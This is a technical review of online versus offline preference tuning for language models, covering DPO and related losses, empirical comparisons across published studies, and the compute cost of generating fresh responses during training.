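# Online and offline preference tuning of language models: the cost of fresh responses and the case for selective sampling

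## How preference tuning works and what makes it online or offline

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using comparisons between responses. A person or another AI system marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes that response more probable relative to the worse one. In offline tuning, developers collect all the comparisons before training begins. In online tuning, they keep generating and comparing new responses from the model as it changes. Most published comparisons favour online tuning, but generating new responses is slow. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *OPTune* that it took 71.8% of the time in their online runs. Several research groups have since looked for ways to keep the benefit while generating less.

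### From example answers to preference pairs

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards.

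After pretraining a model on a large body of text, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they gather prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. SFT gives the model examples to imitate but none to avoid, and good answers take a lot of effort to write. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected.

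Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made such pairs a standard part of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Labellers compared outputs from the company's models, and their preferences served as the reward signal. The labellers found that the resulting models followed explicit constraints more reliably.

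### The reward model and the penalty for drifting

RLHF first turns the comparisons into a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score r(x, y). The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

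Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. Developers train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The second step trains the policy to produce responses with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model:

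$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. With too much optimization, the reward model's score can keep rising while real quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

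The standard algorithm for this step, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses from the policy, scores them and shifts probability toward those that did better than expected. PPO can use slightly outdated samples because it reweights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clips that ratio. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common in training models for mathematical reasoning, samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classes both algorithms as online because they need new responses throughout training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent systems combine SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement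 learning in several stages.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the RLHF objective without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a short piece of algebra. For any reward function r, the policy that maximizes the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

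In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and inflates those of high-reward responses. Z(x) rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\Big]$$

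The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of a response. Writing it as r̂, and the chosen and rejected responses as y⁺ and y⁻, the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

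and its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^-|x)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, which is large when the implicit rewards rank the rejected response above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weight.

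Suppose β is 0.1. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the loss is log 2 (about 0.69) and the weight is 0.5. Later in training, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has a log-ratio of −3, so they are about 7.4 times and one twentieth as probable as under the reference model. The implicit rewards are now 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.47, and the weight is σ(−0.5), about 0.38, so the pair still affects the policy, but less than at the start. If the judge had preferred the other response, the weight would be 0.62.

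The loss depends only on the margin. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47, so DPO can lower the loss on a pair while both responses become less probable.

The weight also never reaches zero, however wide the margin grows. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace a weakness of DPO to this. If one response wins every recorded comparison, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward, and the KL penalty loses its hold whatever the value of β. This happens easily with small samples, since a response that 80% of people prefer may well win all of its two or three comparisons. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the gap between the two log-ratios a finite target:

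$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β at 0.1, the target is 5, which equals the gap in the worked example, so IPO would leave that gap unchanged, while DPO would keep widening it.

### The offline and online loops

These formulas don't specify where the two responses come from. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for a dataset that already exists, and most developers first used it that way. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the same losses to responses that the policy had just produced.

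| Step | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Collect responses once, before training, from the starting model or from other models | Draw two or more responses per prompt from the current policy |
| Score | Judge them once | Judge each new batch as it arrives |
| Pair | Store a fixed set of chosen and rejected responses | Form new pairs from the new scores |
| Update | Make all updates on the stored pairs | Update the policy, then return to sampling |

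Developers need a rule for pairing responses when a prompt has more than two. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to open-ended prompts. For mathematics problems, where software can check the answer, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one and skipped problems where the responses were all correct or all incorrect. The update is the same as in offline DPO. In principle the policy's parameters now influence the data as well as the loss, but Guo and colleagues treat the sampled responses as fixed when they compute the gradient.

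Lanchantin and colleagues place online and offline tuning on a single scale, s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates responses. At s = 1, every batch comes from the latest policy, and tuning is fully online. At s = ∞, the copy never changes, so every response comes from the starting model and tuning is offline. Values in between give semi-online tuning. At s = 10, for example, a response may come from a policy up to nine updates old.

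Authors do not use the labels consistently, which matters when comparing their results. Chen and colleagues generate responses for all 48,000 of their prompts, train on them, and then repeat the cycle. They call this online DPO, but it is semi-online with a large s, since many updates separate one refresh from the next. The meaning of "offline" also varies. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, the model being tuned generates the offline responses before training begins. Chen and colleagues' offline baseline, Zephyr-7B-beta, was trained on responses from other models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. A comparison with that baseline therefore changes both when the responses were written and which model wrote them.

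The reference model may also be updated during training. Lanchantin and colleagues either freeze it or update it together with the generating copy, while Chen and colleagues use the policy from the previous round. Updating the reference keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself rather than to the SFT model, so its total drift from the SFT model can grow larger than one would expect from β alone.

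A related term is on-policy, which describes a response generated by the current version of the policy being trained. Guo and colleagues point out that a dataset sampled from the starting model stops being on-policy after the first update, and that the mismatch between the data and the policy then grows. If another model generated the responses, the mismatch exists from the start.

### Two meanings of "online"

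In one common setup, "online" means that a fixed reward model scores fresh responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this setup in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their offline method trains the policy directly on a set of preference pairs. Their online method trains a preference model on the same pairs, then uses it to label the responses the policy generates, so it uses no additional human judgement.

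Any advantage for the online method is puzzling because its extra labels are extrapolated from old data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such as learning a game, acting in the environment reveals true rewards that a fixed dataset lacks, so online learning is expected to do better. In preference tuning, the extra labels may be poor because the reward model learned from one set of responses and must score another. Theory offers no obvious reason for a gap either. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy when the reward model fits the preferences perfectly. The advantage that Tang and colleagues measured must therefore come from practical factors, such as limited data, imperfect fitting or the course that training takes.

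"Online" can also mean that both the responses and the judgements are fresh. Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS and had a much larger language model, PaLM 2-L, choose between each new pair of responses during training. These judgements provide new information about what counts as a good answer at every step, which makes an advantage over offline tuning easier to understand.

Their own results show how much the judge contributes. A version of online DPO that they trained on scores from a fixed reward model won fewer than 30% of its comparisons with the version that had the live judge. On a summarization task, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L as judge, but in only 36% with the small PaLM 2-XS, although human raters scored the XS-judged model and the offline model about the same (3.41 and 3.46 out of 5). Because such results combine the effect of fresh responses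 with the effect of a better judge, they cannot show on their own whether a model benefits from practising on its own output.

### Win rates

Most of the figures in this field are win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer them, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that matches the baseline gets 50%.

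Such judges favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that prompting the baseline model to be detailed rather than concise raised its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, the paper fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model is answering, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the same two prompts gave win rates of 41.9% for concise answers and 51.6% for detailed ones. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. It does not address the judges' other biases, such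 as favouring answers that contain lists.

Two win rates are comparable only if the baseline and the judge are the same. The online DPO model of Lanchantin and colleagues had a length-controlled win rate of 83.1% with one version of GPT-4 as judge and 60.1% with another, GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues instead report a "win score", which is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. A model that wins 60 comparisons out of 100 and loses 40 has a win rate of 60% and a win score of 70.

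## The case for training on fresh responses

Supporters of online tuning argue that a model improves most when training corrects its current mistakes. Users will read the model's own responses, but the stored responses used in offline tuning resemble these less and less as training proceeds. If another model wrote the stored responses, developers can reduce the initial mismatch by first fine-tuning the model being tuned on them, as Guo and colleagues note, but the mismatch still grows during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the loss as eventually "optimizing on an irrelevant distribution".

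Fresh responses keep the training data matched to the policy's current behavior. Suppose a model often invents references. Some of its sampled responses will contain invented references and others won't, so a good judge can prefer the ones without them, and training can make the problem less common. As it becomes less common, fewer pairs will differ in this way, and the remaining pairs will reflect whatever the model still gets wrong. A fixed dataset may contain no examples of invented references, and any it does contain will stay in the data long after the model has stopped inventing them.

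The mismatch can also build up within a single response. A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, so an odd early choice can lead to a context that appears in no stored response. Zhao and colleagues describe this in terms of states, meaning the prompt plus the text written so far. On-policy training improves the model's choices in the states it reaches. Training on other models' responses may put effort into states it rarely reaches, but it can also show the model good behaviour that it would hardly ever produce on its own.

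Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a small example of what can go wrong with fixed pairs. A prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 50% each and never produces y₃. The dataset holds a single pair, in which y₁ beat y₂. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{b}{a}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

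This reaches its minimum of zero when b = 0, for any a above zero. A policy that always answers y₁ reaches that minimum, but so does one that answers y₁ 10% of the time and y₃ the other 90%, even though nobody has judged y₃. PPO rules out the second policy because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, and the penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never gives. Online DPO has a different safeguard. If y₃ became common, it would appear among the sampled responses, and the judge would compare it with y₁.

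Training may never reach such a policy, since many others minimize the loss equally well. But in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu, Fu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of a response that was not in the data, from 0.11 to 0.23.

### Human ratings of online tuning

Guo and colleagues ran an early test of the argument. They trained a PaLM 2-XS policy with three losses, DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), each in an offline and an online version. SLiC stops training on a pair once the chosen response leads by a set margin. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully and avoiding harmful answers. In the online version, PaLM 2-L judged each pair in both orders, because such judges can favour whichever response comes first.

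Three human raters then scored responses from the trained models on a scale of 1 to 5 and picked the best. They preferred the online version in all five comparisons.

| Task | Loss | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Mean score, online | Mean score, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Summarization | IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
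| Summarization | SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

On summarization, with Google's Gemini Pro as judge, the offline DPO model's win rate against the SFT model fell sharply at around 3,500 training steps, while the online DPO model's win rate kept rising and was higher after 4,000. This fits the idea that stored pairs become less useful as the policy changes, but ordinary overfitting to a limited dataset would look much the same.

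The online models wrote considerably longer responses, which raters tend to like. Guo and colleagues grouped the summaries by length to check whether length explained the result. They found that the online model's summaries were still better at a given length.

The difference in labels is harder to discount. The offline models learned from human preferences and the online models from PaLM 2-L's, so the judge changed along with the responses. On summarization, as the previous section described, online DPO lost its lead when a small model did the judging. But in a further experiment on helpfulness, online DPO beat offline DPO in 59% of comparisons even though the training judge, PaLM 2-XS, was weaker than the policy, PaLM 2-S. With PaLM 2-L as the training judge, the figure was 89%. Gemini Pro picked the winners in these comparisons. A strong judge helps a great deal, but on this task online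 tuning did better even without one.

### The same labels, compared at equal drift

Tang and colleagues removed the difference in labels between the online and offline methods. They trained a model with 11 billion parameters on an existing preference dataset, treated its judgements as the truth, and used it to relabel every pair. Both methods then learned from the relabelled pairs, though the online method did so through a preference model trained on them. The preference model and the policy each had 770 million parameters. Both methods used the IPO loss and started from the same SFT model. That SFT model had already been trained on all the responses in the dataset, so the initial mismatch was small, and most of the remaining mismatch was the kind that grows during training.

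How fast the policy changes depends on the method, the learning rate and the value of β. Comparing the two methods after the same number of steps could therefore mean comparing a model that has barely changed with one that is already over-optimized. To avoid this, Tang and colleagues plotted the win rate of each saved version of a model against its KL divergence from the SFT model. They considered a method better if it achieved a higher win rate at the same divergence. To measure win rates, they used the 11-billion-parameter model to compare each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

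They ran this experiment on four datasets: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. In each case the win rate rose with KL divergence, peaked and then fell. Online tuning generally had a higher win rate at the same divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, by a large margin for summarization and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two. The setup favored the offline method in one respect, because they tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for it but only one configuration for the online method. A later section covers their tests of several explanations for the gap.

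However, KL divergence doesn't measure the computing that developers pay for. The online method must train a preference model and generate every response, and Tang and colleagues deliberately left this computing out of their comparison. Their curves therefore can't show which method gives the better model for a given amount of computing. They do suggest that longer training alone would not have let the offline method catch up, since some offline runs lasted 20,000 steps, five times as long as the online ones, and still peaked lower. A developer who chose the offline method could spend the savings on collecting more preference pairs, which the experiment did not try. Two policies with equal KL divergence have also moved equally far from the SFT model, but they may have changed in different ways.

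The simulated preferences may also make online tuning look better than it is. The 11-billion-parameter model's judgements are far more consistent than those of a group of human raters, and the smaller preference model belongs to the same T5X family. The smaller model may therefore learn these judgements more easily than human ones, and online tuning depends on how well it learns them. The gap between online and offline tuning narrowed slowly in experiments with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, and the two methods became hard to distinguish on the Chatbot Arena data.

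### Repeated rounds of DPO

In early 2024, much of the debate was about whether to use DPO or PPO. DPO did well on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and other leading products relied on PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues found that a well-tuned PPO beat DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. PPO differs from DPO in its loss as well as in its use of fresh responses, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for online tuning. Their results for iterative DPO are more direct evidence. Iterative DPO is a form of semi-online tuning with a long interval between refreshes, and a reward model labelled the new responses in each round.

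The clearest gain was in safety. Xu, Fu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B using a dataset of safety comparisons. When they started from a model with general instruction training and ran DPO on the stored pairs, 55.4% of the resulting model's responses were safe. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe responses, which reduces its initial mismatch with the data, raised the share to 71.8%. When they started from the same fine-tuned model but ran DPO on its own responses instead of the stored pairs, the share reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as with PPO.

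Filtering the stored pairs achieved much of this safety gain without any new responses. Offline DPO reached 95.8% after the researchers removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. Iterative DPO also didn't improve helpfulness, scoring −2.96 after four rounds, compared with −1.62 for DPO on the unfiltered stored pairs and +4.47 for PPO from the same starting model. Some of iterative DPO's extra safety may have come from less helpful answers.

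On general dialogue, iterative DPO raised the score given by a separate reward model from 0.611 to 0.678. The difference was smaller in GPT-4's evaluation, where each DPO model beat the dataset's chosen responses 55% of the time.

In programming, DPO made a model worse even with fresh responses. Xu, Fu and colleagues tested Code Llama 34B on competition problems, allowing ten submissions per problem. The SFT model solved 15.2% of them. Offline DPO reduced this to zero and iterative DPO to 3.2%, while PPO raised it to 22.4%. Poor judging can't explain the failure, since test cases determined which programs were correct. These models are old, but the result qualifies the case for fresh responses, because training on current mistakes helps only if the loss can turn the comparisons into better responses.

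### Mixed results on newer models

Later comparisons hold more of the training method constant. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) uses DPO throughout and changes only the source of the responses. It reports confirming the hypothesis that on-policy responses help mostly on tasks with right and wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference to open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It also notes that the gap Tang and colleagues found was smallest on the Chatbot Arena data, which consist of general questions from the public.

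The policy's starting quality also matters, because a model has little to learn from choosing among its own responses if even the best are poor. *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that on-policy pairs worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already instruction-tuned. For the weaker Mistral-Base, pairs from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than on-policy pairs. The paper suggests that the larger model's responses were so much better that their quality outweighed the mismatch with the policy's own distribution.

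Fresh sampling can also give a policy more opportunity to exploit a flawed reward model. *CroCo* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on EuroLLM-9B, using the same reward model for both. On Danish tasks, the offline model's average score rose by about 0.6 and stayed there, while the online model's remained within 0.2 of its starting point. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy keeps shifting towards whatever the reward model overrates and then receives high scores for it. In offline training, the reward model labels the data once, so the policy cannot influence which responses are scored. Tang and colleagues' online method also used a fixed preference model, yet it outperformed offline training. The difference in *CroCo* is small and comes from one model, but it shows that online training does not always have the advantage.

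Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Apertus 1.5*, a report on a family of open models from Swiss research institutions. They ran offline and online DPO from the same starting models, with prompts from the same collection.

| Starting model | Measure | Before DPO | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, after SFT | IFEval | 80.2 | 80.0 | 86.1 |
| 8B, after SFT | Multi-IF | 74.0 | 77.2 | 81.4 |
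| 8B, intermediate SFT version | Development average | 51.4 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| 8B, intermediate SFT version | Held-out average | 49.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| 8B, intermediate SFT version | AlpacaEval | 20.4 | 49.9 | 38.6 |
| 70B, after reinforcement learning | Overall average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| 70B, after reinforcement learning | Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| 70B, after reinforcement learning | Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |

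IFEval and Multi-IF test whether a model follows instructions that software can check, such as a word limit. Online DPO did much better than offline DPO on both. On IFEval, it matched a separate reinforcement learning stage that rewarded the model directly for meeting such constraints, even though the judge for online DPO rated only general helpfulness. These results fit the hypothesis in *SIMPLEMIX*, but the mathematics scores don't. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the intermediate 8B model scored 81.3 after offline DPO and 81.0 after online DPO.

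Offline DPO did better than online DPO on conversational tests at both model sizes. Its training responses came from 24 other models, some far larger than Apertus, so the policy was learning from writing that it could not yet produce. Judges' preference for long answers may account for part of the lead, since the 70B model's responses averaged 501 tokens after offline DPO and 231 after online DPO. The online run also used settings chosen for the 8B model. Training an earlier 70B model with the same settings had cut its programming score from 60.5 to 44.3, and a lower learning rate with a stronger KL penalty prevented the damage. For the released 70B model, Xu, Turki and colleagues ran offline DPO first, then online DPO.

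The offline and online runs also used different judges and different forms of the DPO loss, and their responses differed in which model wrote them and how recently. A software error in an earlier set of 8B runs helps to separate these last two differences. Runs that were meant to be online took all their responses from the initial policy, so they were in effect offline runs on the model's own responses. The best of them still raised the IFEval score from 71.7 to 77.8, while training on other models' responses raised it only to 72.6. Much of the benefit for instruction following may therefore come from using the model's own responses, even if they are never refreshed. Lanchantin and colleagues tested the effect of response age more directly by varying only how often they refreshed the model copy that generates responses.

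## What fresh responses cost and why they are hard to parallelize

Online tuning is slow mainly because language models generate text far more slowly than they process existing text. A GPU (the type of processor that runs these models) can process all the tokens of an existing response at once during training, but it must generate a new response one token at a time. For each new token, it also has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the calculation. Generating many responses in parallel helps because the GPU can use each fetch for all of them, but no single response finishes sooner.

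Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, measured how long a model with 30 billion parameters spent reading and writing tokens while it worked on software bugs. In one interval, the model read 96.7% of the tokens in 26.5% of the time and wrote the other 3.3% in 73.5% of the time. Writing a token took about 80 times as long as reading one.

### Waiting for the longest response and the next update

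Responses in a batch vary in length, and the update usually can't begin until the last one is finished. In an example from *EfficientRollout* (2026) with Qwen2.5-7B, half of the responses finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30 seconds, but the whole batch took about 88 seconds. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, monitored 64 GPUs during the training of a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The first GPU to finish its share of a batch sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

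Continuous batching reduces this waste by starting a new prompt as soon as any response finishes. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the research institute Ai2, estimates that fixed batches would have wasted up to 54% of the compute used for generation, because the models' responses averaged 14,628 tokens but could run to about 32,000.

Strict online tuning limits this remedy because the GPUs soon run out of prompts they can start. The next batch must come from the updated policy, and the update requires the whole current batch. Generation and training therefore take turns, and if they run on separate GPUs, one group waits while the other works. Developers can avoid the wait by continuing to generate with slightly outdated weights, but this makes the responses stale.

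Adding GPUs does not speed up generation proportionally. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of GPUs generating responses from 16 to 24, generation time fell by only 10.3%. The extra GPUs hold more copies of the model, so each copy handles fewer responses and each fetch of its weights is used for fewer of them. They estimated that even with unlimited GPUs and one response at a time on each copy, generation would take 216 seconds per step, compared with 164 seconds for training.

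Offline responses are also generated one token at a time, but with much less waiting. The models that generate them don't change, so a developer can divide the prompts among any number of machines and run them whenever capacity is free. A very long response delays only the completion of the dataset. The same is true between refreshes in semi-online tuning, when generation is what Lanchantin and colleagues call "embarrassingly parallel."

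The finished pairs can also be reused. Ai2 trained its 32B model on stored pairs at several learning rates, which took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run. The same search with online tuning would have needed new responses for every learning rate. Other developers can use the pairs too. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on a preference dataset that Ai2 published.

### How the time divides

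Chen and colleagues found that online DPO spent 71.8% of its time on generation, 0.1% on scoring and 28.1% on training. They used a 7B model on eight A100 GPUs, limited responses to 512 tokens, and chose batch sizes that made good use of the GPUs in both generation and training. Because they generated responses in full rounds, switching between generation and training can account for little of the 71.8%. Generation would probably take a larger share in strict online tuning, which refreshes the responses after every update.

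More recent measurements come mostly from reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and agent tasks, where responses are much longer. A study by He and colleagues found that generation took 84% of the time for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model when responses were limited to 16,000 tokens. The share exceeded 95% when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more.

Generation's share is not always this large. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, survey earlier measurements ranging from about 70% to over 90%. In their own test, which used the shorter responses of a production service, the share was 49%, and it rose to 58% with longer reasoning. The share can also change during a run as responses lengthen. In He and colleagues' training, the average response grew from about 1,000 to 10,000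 tokens in 320 steps.

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, add another delay because they have to wait for those tools to run. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) trained a software agent that reads code, runs commands and edits files. Each update used about 1,000 attempts, each up to 131,072 tokens long, and took 22.4 minutes on average, with three machines generating and one training. At any moment, about a third of the open sessions were waiting between turns for a command to finish, a wait that faster text generation wouldn't shorten. Attempts also differ greatly in length. In measurements reported in *Libra* (2026), the longest 10% accounted for more than half of generation time.

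### How much time partial regeneration saves

A developer who can't afford to regenerate every response can regenerate some and reuse the rest. Suppose generation takes a share g of the original time, and the developer regenerates responses for only a fraction ρ of the prompts but still trains on all of them. Generation time falls from g to ρg, while everything else still takes 1 − g. The speedup is

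$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-g) + \rho g}$$

With Chen and colleagues' g of 0.718 and ρ = 0.7, the new time is 0.282 + 0.503, or about 0.785 of the original, which gives a speedup of 1.27. At ρ = 0.5, the speedup is 1.56. Even if generation took no time, the speedup could not exceed 3.55, because training would still take 28% of the original time. Chen and colleagues report speedups of 1.27 to 1.56, which match the formula so exactly that they may have calculated them from the time split instead of timing complete runs.

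The same calculation for other measurements shows how much the benefit depends on g:

| Measurement | Generation share | Speedup at ρ = 0.7 | Speedup at ρ = 0.5 | Speedup with no generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gholipour and colleagues, shorter responses | 49% | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.96 |
| Gholipour and colleagues, longer reasoning | 58% | 1.21 | 1.41 | 2.38 |
| Chen and colleagues, online DPO | 71.8% | 1.27 | 1.56 | 3.55 |
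| He and colleagues, programming | 84% | 1.34 | 1.72 | 6.25 |
| He and colleagues, mathematics | 91% | 1.38 | 1.83 | 11.1 |

*TAILROLL* (2026) allows a check of the formula against a real run, though its method speeds up generation without skipping any prompts. Generation took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second step, so g was 0.62. The method cut generation time by 33.9%. The formula predicts a speedup of 1.27 from that cut, and the measured speedup was 1.28.

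Skipping prompts may save less than the formula suggests if a few long responses determine the total generation time. In the example from *EfficientRollout*, a developer could drop 99% of the responses and still wait 88 seconds if the longest one remained. This matters less with a limit like the 512 tokens Chen and colleagues used, because no response can run very long.

The formula can also understate the benefit, because it assumes that generation and training run one after the other. In one of Ai2's main reinforcement learning runs for Olmo 3, they overlapped. Generation took up the whole of each step, about 1,000 seconds, while training ran for only 125 of those seconds. Halving the generation time would have halved the step time, and training would have become the bottleneck only if generation had been more than eight times faster.

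A faster round is useful only if the model doesn't need many more rounds. Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the resources needed to reach a given level of quality, which depend on the time per round and the number of rounds. By this standard, the 1.56× speedup at ρ = 0.5 would disappear if training on half-old data took 56% more rounds. Of the 80 methods they compare, only 12 report reducing both the resources generation takes and the amount of generation needed for learning.

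### Generation, scoring and human labels

Scoring took 0.1% of the time in Chen and colleagues' runs because a reward model reads a finished response and outputs a single number. Scoring takes longer when a judge writes out its verdict or when software runs the response as a program. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that scoring took 5% to 13% of each step for a 14B model trained on mathematics, code and tasks judged by a 7B language model.

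Speed can therefore influence which judge developers use. For the online stage of Apertus 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues replaced the much larger judge from their offline stage with Qwen3.6-27B. They also had it rate only helpfulness instead of averaging four ratings. They found the smaller judge did at least as well on outside tests of preference judgement. A developer without a small judge this good would have to accept slower training or worse labels.

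Human labels have a separate budget. People can compare stored responses over several weeks, but a training run can't pause after each batch to wait for them. Most online tuning therefore uses a reward model or an AI judge, and developers pay for human comparisons only when they build or update it. Chen and colleagues used an existing reward model, so their time breakdown doesn't include collecting the human comparisons used to build it.

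Getting more from each human comparison can require generating more responses. Suppose a developer generates eight responses to a prompt and asks a person to compare the two most informative. The number of comparisons stays the same, but the model generates four times as many responses as for an ordinary pair. With Chen and colleagues' time split, a round would take about 3.2 times as long, not counting the person's time. This may be worthwhile if expert labels are expensive, but not if a reward model supplies labels almost for free.

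Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* that discarding uninformative pairs after generation saves only training time, since the model has already written all the responses. Generation takes 71.8% of the time, so even eliminating training time entirely would give at most a 1.39-fold speedup. Their method, DOTA, chooses prompts before generating and trains only on the resulting pairs, which reduces both generation and training time. They report similar performance with about a third of the computing needed for the full set of prompts.

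*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) reports an offline method that performed about as well as iterative DPO with 42% less training time. The method still requires training a separate preference model before tuning the policy.

### What model developers use

Recent technical reports describe both offline and online preference stages. Developers who chose online DPO mostly cite the quality of the result. *Ministral 3* (2026), from the French company Mistral, reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO. Mistral's reward model estimates the probability that each response in a pair is better, and the loss uses these probabilities instead of marking one response as the winner.

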